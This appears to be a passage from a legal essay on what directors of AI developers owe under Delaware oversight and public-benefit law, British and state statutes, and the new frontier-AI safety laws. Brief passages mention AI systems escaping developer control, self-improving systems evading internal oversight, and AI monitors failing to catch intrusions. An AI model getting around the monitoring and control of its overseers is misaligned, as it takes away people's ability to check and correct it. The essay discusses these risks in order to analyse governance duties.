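He did reject the idea that directors who focus on one company must ignore everyone else. A company that keeps harming society may become a "pariah", and he wrote that directors can and should consider such harm when they judge what is good for the company in the long term. A board that never asks how a breach at the hospital would affect the company may therefore be failing its own stockholders. The harm to the hospital matters only to the extent that it affects the company.

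Companies that agree with McRitchie can write a different duty into their charters. Laster described three parts of Delaware's corporation law that would probably let them:

- **Limiting the purpose, under section 102(a)(3).** The charter could restrict the company to businesses that benefit diversified investors and do not profit at the expense of the wider economy. A stockholder could then ask a court to declare an action outside that purpose void.
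- **Limiting the powers, under section 102(b)(1).** The charter could let directors use their powers only to promote the welfare of diversified investors.
- **Redirecting the duties, under section 141(a).** The charter could state that directors owe their duties to the corporation for the benefit of its stockholders as diversified investors. Delaware's statute on public benefit corporations redirects directors' duties in a comparable way, and OpenAI's charter redirects them further on safety.

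Laster didn't need any of this to decide the case, so it does not bind other judges. He also suggested that founders who adopted such a clause could raise money more cheaply if investors wanted it. That seems doubtful. When a company gives up profit to protect the economy, every diversified investor benefits, even those who own none of its stock, so nobody has much reason to pay extra for the shares.

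### Whether boards are free to reduce harm anyway

Jeffrey Gordon, a corporate law professor, agrees that Delaware boards have no duty to reduce externalities. But in *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he argues that Laster's language went too far and might discourage boards from reducing them voluntarily. In his view, the business judgment rule lets directors choose to avoid externalities, and stockholders who disapprove can vote against the directors.

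Gordon's best evidence is that boards already accommodate diversified investors. These investors can spread risk themselves, so they don't want a company to buy unrelated businesses to reduce its own risk, and boards have largely gone along with this. Boards also adopt standard rules on voting and pay to please large funds, even when they privately think other arrangements would suit the company better. Founders with voting control often pursue their own goals, and courts rarely interfere as long as the founder doesn't take more than a fair share of the money. Gordon thinks that if boards can accommodate a founder's wishes, they should be able to accommodate those of diversified investors.

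*Should Corporations Have a Purpose?*, by Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon, also concludes that existing law gives managers ample discretion to consider other groups. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and scholars whose summaries of the law influence courts, goes further in one respect. Its draft statement of the corporate objective, which CLS Blue Sky Blog (2022) quotes and criticizes, would let a corporation devote "a reasonable amount of resources" to public welfare even if this adds nothing to its value. The draft gives no figure, and it is unclear whether a $3 billion delay would qualify.

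Gordon and Laster would give the same advice to a board that expects a delay to pay off eventually. They differ over a board that expects the delay to cost stockholders money even in the long run. Gordon appears to think such a board may delay if its stockholders acquiesce, while on Laster's account it would be abandoning its duty by delaying. A court would rarely have to choose between these views, because directors seldom admit that they expect a long-run loss. After *eBay v. Newmark*, though, a lawyer would be unwise to tell a board that it could safely admit this.

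### The portfolio argument in numbers

If boards may listen to diversified investors, those investors' preferences matter. Suppose that in the release example, publicly listed companies would bear 30% of the $5 trillion harm, and listed rivals would gain two thirds of the profit the developer loses by delaying. An investor who owns a slice of the whole market would then count the costs and benefits as follows.

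| Billions of dollars | Developer alone | Whole portfolio | Society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected loss avoided by delaying | 0.2 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Cost of delaying | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Net effect | 2.8 loss | 0.5 gain | 4 gain |

The cost to society is lower than in the earlier comparison because the rivals' $2 billion gain now offsets most of the developer's loss. The portfolio column excludes the compensation that the developer would pay after a disaster. Including it would change the result by less than $0.2 billion.

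The delay benefits the portfolio investor but not the developer considered alone. But the investor would prefer an early release if less than 20% of the harm fell on listed companies, or if rivals picked up less than half of the lost profit. The calculation leaves out the 70% of the harm that falls outside listed companies, on people such as the hospital's patients and on the hospital itself if it is a charity.

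If customers switch to rivals whose models are just as dangerous, the delay may prevent very little harm. A diversified investor would then want all the developers to wait. That could be good for safety, but companies that agree to hold back products can also raise prices. Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, two law professors whom Laster cites, call this the portfolio view's "dark side". When competing companies all produce less and charge more, the portfolio gains at the public's expense.

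Directors would also need to know what else their stockholders own and how a decision would affect those holdings. Richard Booth, another scholar whom Laster discusses, favoured the focus on a single company partly because deciding for diversified investors is so difficult. A developer's board may already find it hard to estimate how a release would affect its own business.

### Stockholders who care about more than money

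In their reply to Friedman, Hart and Zingales observe that many investors are not purely selfish, contrary to the portfolio argument's assumption. Someone who pays more for an electric car in order to pollute less would presumably accept a slightly lower return from a company that pollutes less. Hart and Zingales therefore want companies to maximize shareholder welfare, which includes what shareholders care about besides money, and suggest letting shareholders vote on such trade-offs.

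If stockholders voted on whether to delay the release, even slight altruism could lead small holders to support the delay. A stockholder who owns a millionth of the developer would lose $2,800, her share of the company's $2.8 billion loss, while everyone else would gain about $4 billion. If she cares about other people's money even a millionth as much as her own, that gain is worth about $4,000 to her and she will vote for the delay. A founder with 13.6% of the stock, which was Zuckerberg's share of Meta according to McRitchie's complaint, would lose about $380 million, so he would vote for the delay only if he valued a stranger's dollar at around nine cents or more.

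At Meta, Zuckerberg has most of the votes, so the small stockholders' altruism would make no difference. Elsewhere, funds cast many of the votes on behalf of savers and may not know what the savers want. Kahan and Rock, who group this view with the portfolio argument, ask why people who can't agree on a policy as citizens would agree on it as shareholders. Votes are allotted by share, so the rich have more of them, and the hospital's patients may have none. Shareholder welfare protects outsiders only as far as investors care about them, and investors may care less about people in a distant country than about those nearby.

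Delaware law doesn't require boards to take this approach. Laster described directors' obligation as "inherently financial" and wrote that stockholders do not entrust their "hopes and dreams" to the corporation. But Gordon thinks directors may consider their stockholders' non-financial interests.

### Duties in Britain and in other American states

British law requires directors to consider outsiders. Under section 172 of the Companies Act 2006, directors must do what they honestly think is most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members (its shareholders). In doing so, they must "have regard" to matters including long-term consequences, employees' interests, relations with suppliers and customers, and the effect of the company's operations on the community and the environment. The official notes to the *Companies Act 2006* (2006) call this "enlightened shareholder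 value" and explain that the list is not exhaustive.

Tax Research UK's *Companies do not have a duty to maximise their profits* (2011) relies on this section for the claim in its title. The claim is literally correct because the section refers to success, not profit, but directors are still supposed to seek that success for the shareholders' benefit. A British board would probably breach the section if it never considered the hospital, but probably not if it considered the hospital carefully and then released the model for the extra revenue. British and Delaware directors may therefore have different discussions and reach the same decision.

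The hospital couldn't enforce the section in any case. Southgate explains in *Company law and corporate governance* that British directors owe their duties to the company, and only the company has a claim if they breach them. Google DeepMind's London subsidiary is a British company, so section 172 applies to its directors, but they must seek to benefit its shareholder, which is Google's own group.

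Outsiders may have a little more protection if the company is close to collapse. Section 172 is subject to rules that require directors, in some circumstances, to consider the interests of creditors, and a hospital with a claim for damages could be a creditor. In Delaware, directors still owe their duty to the corporation and its stockholders even when the company is nearly insolvent. Once it is insolvent, creditors can bring a derivative suit, but any damages go to the company, and the hospital would have to share them with the company's other creditors.

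Delaware has no constituency statute, but many other American states passed one during the takeover battles of the 1980s. These statutes let directors consider employees, suppliers, customers, communities and other groups. Pennsylvania's adds that directors needn't treat any one group's interests as dominant, so a Pennsylvania board could delay the release for the sake of the community without finding a benefit to stockholders.

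These statutes nearly always permit boards to consider other groups' interests but don't require it. Connecticut, unusually, once required directors of listed companies to consider other groups in certain mergers and takeovers. According to *Corporate Purpose*, an article on the American Law Institute's project, boards have no obligation to give weight to other groups' interests when these diverge from stockholders', either in Delaware or in the states with constituency statutes. The hospital would have no stronger claim against a Pennsylvania board that ignored it than against a Delaware one. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021), in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, examined how corporate leaders had used such discretion and concluded that relying on it is an inadequate way to protect anyone but stockholders.

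## The duty to monitor safety and obey the law

Directors of a Delaware company must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting the company's most serious risks to them, and they must not ignore the warnings they receive. Lawyers call this the oversight duty, or the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case about Caremark International, a health care company accused of paying doctors to refer patients to it. A board that never asks about the hospital can get into legal trouble under this duty if a breach there would also endanger the company. Directors must also keep the company within the law, even when breaking it would be profitable.

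Delaware judges have enforced the duty to monitor mainly when a company was breaking the law. A new statute on AI safety can therefore change what a developer's directors owe their company, even if it never mentions directors.

### What the duty requires

The board first needs a way to find out about dangers. At the developer in the release example, the board could have a committee review the testers' results before every release, and could tell staff which incidents they must report to directors within a day. Directors have wide freedom in designing such a system. A court will ask whether they made a real effort to have a system for informing the board, not whether they chose the best one.

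Directors then have to respond to serious warnings, which lawyers call red flags. Suppose the committee learns that the filters failed in one test out of twenty and that criminals have already used the previous model against hospitals. The directors would be taking a legal risk if they took no action.

Even a serious failure at either stage doesn't make a director liable unless she acted in bad faith. Judges don't want stockholders to get around charters that excuse carelessness by calling it a failure of oversight. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022) lists three kinds of bad faith: pursuing some purpose other than the company's interests, intending to break the law, and deliberately failing to act despite a known duty.

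The duty to monitor requires directors to inform themselves about risks and pay attention to them, but it doesn't require them to be cautious. A board that studies the 0.2% chance of a $5 trillion disaster, debates it all day and then votes for the early release has met this duty. It has breached no other duty if the release is lawful and the directors honestly believe it is good for the company. Because the duty to monitor exists to protect the company, it might not require directors to consider a danger that could ruin a hospital but would barely reduce the developer's profits.

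### Two suits that survived and one that failed

The right to sue directors belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to sue. A stockholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf must allege specific facts showing that the board can't decide fairly, for instance because at least half of its members face a substantial likelihood of liability. Many suits fail this test, which the stockholder must meet before questioning any witnesses, usually with whatever minutes and reports he can get from the company.

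In 2015, listeria, a dangerous bacterium, contaminated products made by Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, and three people died. Blue Bell recalled all its products, closed its plants, laid off over a third of its staff and ran so short of cash that it had to accept an investment that diluted its stockholders. A stockholder sued. The trial court dismissed the suit because Blue Bell did have safety controls, and the real complaint seemed to be that they had worked badly. In *Marchand II v. Barnhill*, a unanimous Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision (Strine, 2019).

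Leo Strine, then the chief justice, focused on what information had reached the directors. According to the complaint, the board had no committee on food safety, no regular process for discussing it and no rule about when managers had to report problems. Managers received warnings during a crucial period, but the directors heard nothing important about them. Blue Bell made only ice cream, so it could not survive unless people trusted its ice cream to be safe. Having no board-level system to monitor such a central risk was enough to suggest bad faith.

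Boeing's position was closer to an AI developer's, because the passengers who died on its aircraft had bought their tickets from airlines and had no contract with Boeing. Two of its 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, new software relied on a single faulty sensor and pushed the plane down. *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) let stockholders pursue claims against the directors. The stockholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt with risk in general, but never mentioned safety in connection with the 737 MAX from the start of the plane's development until its grounding in 2019. Morgan Zurn, the judge, found that the stockholders had adequately alleged both that the board lacked a reporting system and that it failed to respond to a red flag.

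She acknowledged that the suit might seem callous, because the "primary victims" were the dead and their families, while this claim concerned the billions of dollars that Boeing and its investors had lost. The case settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra. The money went to Boeing because the claim belonged to the company.

The facts of the failed suit most resemble those of the release example. Hackers hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network management program sold by the software company SolarWinds. The attack affected up to 18,000 customers, including the Pentagon, and SolarWinds' stock fell almost 40%. The company had used the password "solarwinds123" for at least two years, and its directors had done little to prevent such an attack. One committee heard a single briefing on cybersecurity, in February 2019, and never held the follow-up it had planned. The full board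 did not discuss the subject in the 26 months before the company discovered the attack.

Judge Sam Glasscock nevertheless dismissed the suit, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed his decision. Two working committees were responsible for cybersecurity and one of them had discussed it, so the board had some system for overseeing it. An outsider had warned the company's technical staff about the password, but nobody alleged that the directors had known. SolarWinds hadn't broken any law either. The federal guidance that the stockholders cited was about what companies must disclose, and the stock exchange's guide to cybersecurity wasn't binding. Glasscock also doubted whether a crime by outsiders was closely enough connected to anything the board had done.

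An AI developer would probably make that last argument too, since the intruder, not the company, commits the crime against the hospital. But it seems weaker for a developer, because SolarWinds was itself a victim of the hackers, whereas the developer in the example would have sold the intruder a tool after its own testers found that it helped with break-ins.

### Breaking the law and taking a business risk

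In 2010 an explosion at a West Virginia coal mine owned by Massey Energy killed 29 miners. Massey had already pleaded guilty to criminal charges over mine safety, and its chief executive, Don Blankenship, had publicly called it silly to think regulators knew more about safety than he did. When Massey agreed to sell itself to a competitor the next year, stockholders asked a court to stop the sale, partly because they feared losing their claims against the directors. The Delaware Business Court Insider (2011) reported that Strine, then a trial judge, refused to stop the sale but thought the stockholders had probably stated a Caremark claim.

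He wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." The state allows corporations to pursue only lawful business by lawful means. A director who knowingly causes a company to break the law is therefore disloyal to the company, even if she expects the profit to exceed the fine.

Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued in 1982 that managers should break some economic regulations when doing so is profitable, because the size of the penalty shows how much legislators want companies to give up to comply. This argument has some force if the penalty roughly matches the harm, but much less when the law caps the penalty far below the harm, as AI safety laws often do.

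Courts treat lawful risks very differently, because deciding how much risk to take is a board's central job. In 2009 a Delaware judge dismissed most of a suit over Citigroup's enormous losses on subprime mortgages. Stockholders had claimed that the directors missed the signs of a coming crisis. Vice Chancellor Glasscock observed in 2022 that no Delaware court had ever imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, although he could imagine an extreme case in which one might.

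Suppose a statute forbids the release until the filters pass a certain test. The board must obey it, even if ignoring it would earn the developer $3 billion and cost it a $10 million fine. Without the statute, the board may release the same model for the same profit, with the same danger to the hospital. Harm to outsiders thus constrains a board mainly when the law forbids that harm or specifies how the company must manage it.

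Even a strong claim can be dismissed before trial. When Massey's sale closed, its former stockholders no longer held Massey shares and so lost the right to sue on its behalf. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed their suit in *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation*. In a separate criminal case, a jury convicted Blankenship in 2015 of conspiring to violate mine safety standards, and he served a year in prison.

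### What the AI safety statutes require

California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law that covers the most capable AI models, often called frontier models. The EU's law comes with a voluntary Code of Practice, which has a chapter on safety and security.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk covered | "Catastrophic risk": death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of a listed kind | Largely follows California | "Systemic risk": large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society from the most capable models |
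| Internal governance | Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Largely follows California | Act: assess and reduce systemic risks. Code: adopt a framework and assign responsibilities |
| Role for the board | Directors receive safety staff's internal reports every quarter | None specified | Code: a board committee or other independent body oversees systemic risk |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Code: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
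| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties: 2 August 2025. Fines: 2 August 2026 |

Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties for developers: publishing a safety framework, publishing a report before releasing a new frontier model, sending the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and reporting critical safety incidents. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. A dangerous model trained more efficiently could stay below the computing threshold.

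The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrower than it looks from the figures in the table. A model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or carry out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human supervision. If human attackers direct the model closely, even the $5 trillion disaster in the release example may fall outside the definition. A $50 million breach at one hospital would be too small to count even if the model acted without supervision.

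Suppose instead that the model could carry out the attack by itself. SB 53 still wouldn't forbid the release or set an acceptable level of risk. The developer must explain in its framework how it identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risk and makes sure its staff follow the procedure, and must then comply with that framework. If the framework rules out a release until the filters stop 99% of test attacks, and the directors knowingly approve one at 95%, they have caused the company to break the law.

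The fine for that violation would be at most $1 million, while a delay would cost $3 billion. The duty of loyalty doesn't allow directors of a Delaware company to break the law because paying the fine is cheaper, so for them SB 53 is stricter than its penalties suggest.

The directors could, however, change the framework first. SB 53 lets a developer revise it as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could probably lower its standard to 95%, release the model and publish its justification a few weeks later. That might be embarrassing, but it would be hard to call it illegal. The California Legislature found in *California SB 53* (2025) that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but this finding is not among the duties that the state can enforce.

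SB 53 may affect directors most through its whistleblower protections. A large developer must give employees who work on serious safety risks an anonymous way to report dangers internally, and must share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. At both Blue Bell and SolarWinds, managers or technical staff knew about the problems but didn't tell the board. Directors who receive these quarterly reports would find it harder to say they hadn't known about a danger.

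Under SB 53, a fall in the value of a company's shares also doesn't count as property damage. In a Caremark suit, by contrast, deaths matter legally only because of the losses they cause the company.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026. The amendments aligned the act with California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendments adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

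New York will require developers to report incidents sooner than California does, and a new office in its Department of Financial Services will oversee large developers. But legislators dropped both third-party audits and whistleblower protections from the final version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Directors will therefore have no equivalent of California's quarterly reports from safety staff. Injured people can't sue under the act either, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. The state's attorney general brings the cases, as California's does there.

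The European Union's AI Act requires more of developers. Those whose models pose systemic risk must test the models, assess and reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents, which can include a single death. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter lists four risks they must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. A cyberattack counts even if humans direct it, so the disaster in the release example would be covered. Before going ahead, a developer must decide whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it sets itself.

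The Code is also the most specific of the three about boards. It asks companies to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is adequate. A company can satisfy the oversight part by giving that role to a board committee, such as a risk committee, or to another suitable independent body. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code in 2025, and xAI signed the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, but it still has to obey the Act.

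The difference between the Act and the Code would matter in a Delaware court, because only ignoring the Act is illegal in itself. The Code is like the stock exchange's guide in the SolarWinds case, which the company could ignore without breaking the law. Fines under the Act could influence even a board that cares only about money. Alphabet had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so a fine of 3% would be about $10.5 billion, more than three times the cost of the delay in the example.

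### Applying the oversight duty to AI developers

Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* argues that the Caremark duty already applies to boards whose companies let AI systems improve themselves with little human control. Such a system changes its own code or training, and each version becomes better at making further changes. Some design choices can make this process impossible to monitor, such as not keeping permanent logs or letting the system deploy its own changes without human approval. These choices save money, so companies may make them on purpose.

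If directors were told that a design would leave nobody able to check the system, and they approved it without asking for better controls, a stockholder could use that record as evidence of bad faith. SB 53 would strengthen the case because it requires covered developers to address the risk that models will get around internal oversight, and to report on catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. A developer that failed to do so would be violating a statute, not just making a poor business decision.

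This is a convincing account of what could happen to a board that ignored an explicit warning, but few boards will leave such a clear record. *The Ungovernable Machine* accepts that breaking SB 53's reporting rules doesn't automatically amount to bad faith, and that directors whose lawyers never mentioned the statute are in a different position from directors who knew about it and did nothing. This creates an awkward incentive, because directors may be safest with enough reporting to prove that a system exists but not enough to learn anything alarming. A company lawyer who wanted to protect directors might also prefer to describe safety as a business risk, although the essay recommends the opposite.

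In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, law professor Pierluigi Matera argues that when companies use AI to do the monitoring, the legal standard stays the same but the evidence of good faith changes. Directors can't have ignored a warning that the AI monitor never produced, but they may have ignored signs that the monitor itself was failing. Matera's example is a gap between what the system reports and what regulators or whistleblowers are saying.

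He was writing about companies in general, but AI developers have particular reason to worry about this if they use models to supervise other models. If a board hears of incidents like the three intrusions that Anthropic at first overlooked in its test records, it should ask why the usual monitoring didn't catch them. Directors who kept accepting clean reports from the same system would find it harder to show good faith.

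Officers also have an oversight duty. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that officers must watch for problems within their own areas and report serious ones upwards. In *Algorithmic Oversight*, Matera expects this duty to matter for AI because the officers in charge of technology and compliance are usually closer to the systems than the board is. At OpenAI, where the chief executive or his alternate normally decides on a release, the officers' duty may be as important as the directors'.

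However, stockholders may find the duty hard to enforce. In the Boeing case, Zurn didn't let them pursue a claim against the officers, because they had not shown that the board was incapable of handling it.

### The Meta trial and who received the money

For almost thirty years, no Caremark claim reached trial. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026), the first was a suit against Meta's directors that went to trial on 16 July 2025. It arose from the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their permission. Facebook was already under a federal order to protect users' privacy, so the stockholders could allege that the board had let it break the law. They also claimed that the directors had agreed to an improper $5 billion settlement with the Federal Trade Commission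 to shield Mark Zuckerberg from personal liability.

The stockholders originally wanted at least $7 billion. The parties settled after one day of testimony, before Zuckerberg had to give evidence. A court filing in November revealed that the settlement was for $190 million, less than 3% of the original demand, and a judge approved it in April 2026. Outlook Business' *Meta Directors, Including Mark Zuckerberg, Agree to $190 Mn Settlement* reports that the money comes from directors' insurance rather than from the directors themselves, and that Meta also agreed to strengthen its oversight of privacy and protection of whistleblowers.

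The case showed that stockholders can take an oversight claim to trial and make directors defend their conduct in public. That may frighten other boards more than the settlement payment does. But the case settled before the judge decided whether Meta's directors had acted in bad faith, so other boards still don't know how much evidence it would take to prove bad faith.

Facebook's users had no part in this claim and had to bring a separate class action, which Meta settled for $725 million. The families of people killed in the Boeing crashes also had to bring their own claims.

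In the release example, the hospital would be in the same position, and the stockholders might not have much of a claim either. If an unlawful release earned the company $3 billion and led to a $1 million fine, stockholders would struggle to prove that the company lost anything. At SpaceX, they would need to hold 3% of the stock before bringing such a claim, and Texas law, not Delaware's, would govern the directors' duties. SB 53 can apply to SpaceX's AI models wherever the company is incorporated, but if the board knowingly broke that law, the main consequence might be a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

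## The duty to balance profit and public benefit

Directors at Alphabet and Meta may protect the hospital only as a way to ultimately benefit stockholders. OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must give weight to the hospital's interests for their own sake.

Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013. Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen that trade on stock markets or plan to. Most, such as the eyewear maker Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than the AI developers. Until July 2026, no Delaware court had issued a written decision on what the directors of such a company owe anyone.

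### What the statute requires

Section 365(a) requires the board to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of anyone "materially affected" by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit named in its charter. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines a public benefit broadly, as any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on at least one category of people, organisations, communities or interests other than the stockholders as such. The effect can be artistic, religious or scientific, for example.

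The company must weigh the hospital's interests whichever public benefit it has chosen. For example, a company whose stated benefit is better eyesight must still consider the people who live next to its factory, because its conduct affects them.

The directors owe this balancing duty to the company and its stockholders, even though two of the three interests belong mainly to others. Under section 365(b), nobody gets a claim against a director merely by having an interest in the public benefit or being affected by what the company does. The rule has a practical reason: without it, anyone in the world might be able to sue the directors of a company that promised to benefit humanity.

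The same subsection protects directors from stockholder claims. A director's balancing decision satisfies her fiduciary duties if it was informed and disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Greco and Guarnera (2026) describe this as a statutory business judgment rule in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*.

Section 365(c) gives directors two further protections. First, owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, unless it would also do so at an ordinary corporation. A director with $100 million in stock can therefore normally vote, as a disinterested director, on whether the company should give up $3 billion to protect third parties. Second, where there is no conflict, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of a charter clause that excuses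 directors from damages, unless the charter says otherwise. If the company has such a clause, directors who never balanced anything would probably pay no damages, although a court might still be able to block their decision.

At least once every two years, the company must send its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. Because the board chooses the objectives and standards and also makes the assessment, an AI developer could count the scientists who use its model but describe the risk to hospitals in a few general sentences. The company does not have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require that. CNA's *What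 is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* notes that some companies volunteer for certification by B Lab, a nonprofit that reviews social and environmental practices.

To sue over the balancing duty, stockholders must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the shares trade on a national stock exchange, $2 million worth is enough where that is less than 2%. A stock market listing therefore makes a large developer's directors much easier to sue. If a developer is worth $1 trillion, a 2% stake is worth $20 billion, which very few investors could afford, but a few millionaires could together hold $2 million in shares. OpenAI is not listed, so its stockholders need the full 2%.

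A hospital whose endowment held $2 million of stock in a listed developer could also sue under this rule, but as a stockholder rather than as the victim of a breach.

### MPower and the first court decision

MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation, lends foreign students money to study in the United States. Its agreements with lenders required it to have at least $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025, and it had tried and failed to raise money by selling shares. Two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, had lent it nearly $109 million and already owned about a quarter of its stock. They offered another $20 million on condition that their debt would convert into shares, eventually at $2.25 each. In 2021 investors had valued the shares at $15.50. The conversion would raise the two funds' stake to nearly 85% and reduce everyone else's from 74.5% to about 15%.

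The board gave the decision to a committee of three directors with no stake in the deal. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, and told the adviser to look for financing on better terms. The company's lawyer recommended a stockholder vote and the chief executive agreed, but a director chosen by Tilden Park objected. Stockholders with more than half of the shares also asked for a vote in writing. The committee approved the deal without a vote in March 2025, and holders of nearly 30% of the stock sued.

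The deal transferred control of the company, so at an ordinary corporation the Revlon rule would have required the directors to seek the best price. Cook (2026), in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, held that directors of a public benefit corporation have no such obligation. He pointed out that Delaware judges had used the name Revlon both for an instruction to directors to get the best price and for a stricter test, called enhanced scrutiny, in which the court asks whether the directors behaved reasonably instead of simply deferring to them. The instruction cannot apply to directors who must balance price against other interests.

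The stricter test might still apply, because selling control of a company can tempt directors to serve their own interests whatever the company's legal form. A court applying what Cook called "PBC" enhanced scrutiny might ask whether the directors' balancing fell outside the range of reasonableness. He left open whether courts should ever apply that scrutiny, because he found that section 365(b) protected the committee.

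The stockholders had made that finding easy by accepting that the three directors were disinterested and that they had no facts showing gross negligence. They objected that the adviser should have searched harder for a better deal, for instance by approaching Sallie Mae, a large student lender, but that concerned only the stockholders' money. The complaint did not allege that the committee had failed to inform itself about the students or anyone else the deal might affect. The stockholders later argued in a brief that no balancing had taken place, but plaintiffs cannot use a brief to add allegations to a complaint. They also had no evidence, since they had never used their right to ask for the company's internal records.

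Cook treated the last condition, about sound judgment, as a question of waste. A company commits waste if it gets essentially nothing for what it gives up, and MPower got cash it urgently needed. He dismissed the whole suit, including a claim that the two funds had helped the directors breach their duties. Directors who meet the conditions of section 365(b) have not breached any duty, so no one else can have helped them do so. The same reasoning could protect an investor who pressed an AI developer's board to release a model early.

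Law firms that advise companies welcomed the decision. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco concluded in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that a well-informed board with no conflict of interest and a rational purpose should have "significant protection and flexibility". Wachtell Lipton (2026) cautioned that the public benefit corporation form is "not a free pass" and advised boards to keep a clear record that they had considered the relevant interests. The advice is sensible, although MPower's directors won without having to produce such a record. A board would need one mainly if the stockholders suing it had prepared their case better than MPower's stockholders did.

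Cook wrote in the opinion that stockholders who call directors uninformed must allege that the directors failed to inform themselves "as to the three interests". If stockholders must allege a failure on all three, a board that studied its revenue carefully but never asked about the hospital might still count as informed. That reading would defeat much of the purpose of section 365(a), and Cook made the remark while applying the stricter test only for the sake of argument, so another judge may well read it more narrowly. Cook is a trial judge, and the Delaware Supreme Court could disagree with any of his conclusions.

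### What "balance" leaves undefined

The statute does not weight or rank the three interests. In the release example, delay leaves the stockholders $2.8 billion worse off. It also spares outsiders $4.8 billion in expected harm, which is the $5 billion reduction minus the $0.2 billion that the company would have paid them. A board that counts each dollar of loss to outsiders as 60 cents of loss to stockholders would delay, because 60% of $4.8 billion is slightly more than $2.8 billion. At 50 cents, it would release the model now. Section 365(a) permits either figure and does not require the board to set one.

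The public benefit may not settle the matter either, since it has no agreed unit, unlike profit. One director could sincerely think that delay serves humanity because it halves the risk of a disaster. Another could just as sincerely think that the early release does, because humanity will be safer if careful developers stay ahead of careless ones. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* quotes Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, on the "echo chambers" of Silicon Valley, where people honestly believe that their work is good for humanity. She thinks someone immersed in them might not ask the right questions about how to measure a public benefit.

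It is also unclear who is "materially affected" by a model that people use all over the world. Patients whose records leak surely are. A patient whose doctor reaches the right diagnosis with the model's help presumably is too, and perhaps a translator who loses her job to it. Their interests conflict, and the statute has no rule for weighing them against each other.

The phrase is even harder to apply to risks. Before the release, nobody knows whether the $5 trillion disaster will happen, and someone living in one of the countries at risk faces a 0.2% chance of it. If that chance is too small to affect her materially, the duty leaves out the disasters that the company has the weakest financial incentive to prevent. If it is large enough, the board has to consider the interests of entire populations. The more natural reading is probably that a small chance of a terrible harm can be material,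 but no court has ruled on it.

A legislature writing one statute for eyewear, insurance and AI companies could hardly have set numerical weights for profit and public benefit. The vagueness has also caused problems for companies. The online marketplace Etsy said in 2017 that legal uncertainty was one of its reasons for not becoming a public benefit corporation, according to CNA.

### Anthropic's stated benefit and its warnings to investors

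Anthropic's charter commits it "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". The wording has changed once. Willison (2026) reports that the original 2021 version referred to "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman obtained the documents from the state of Delaware.

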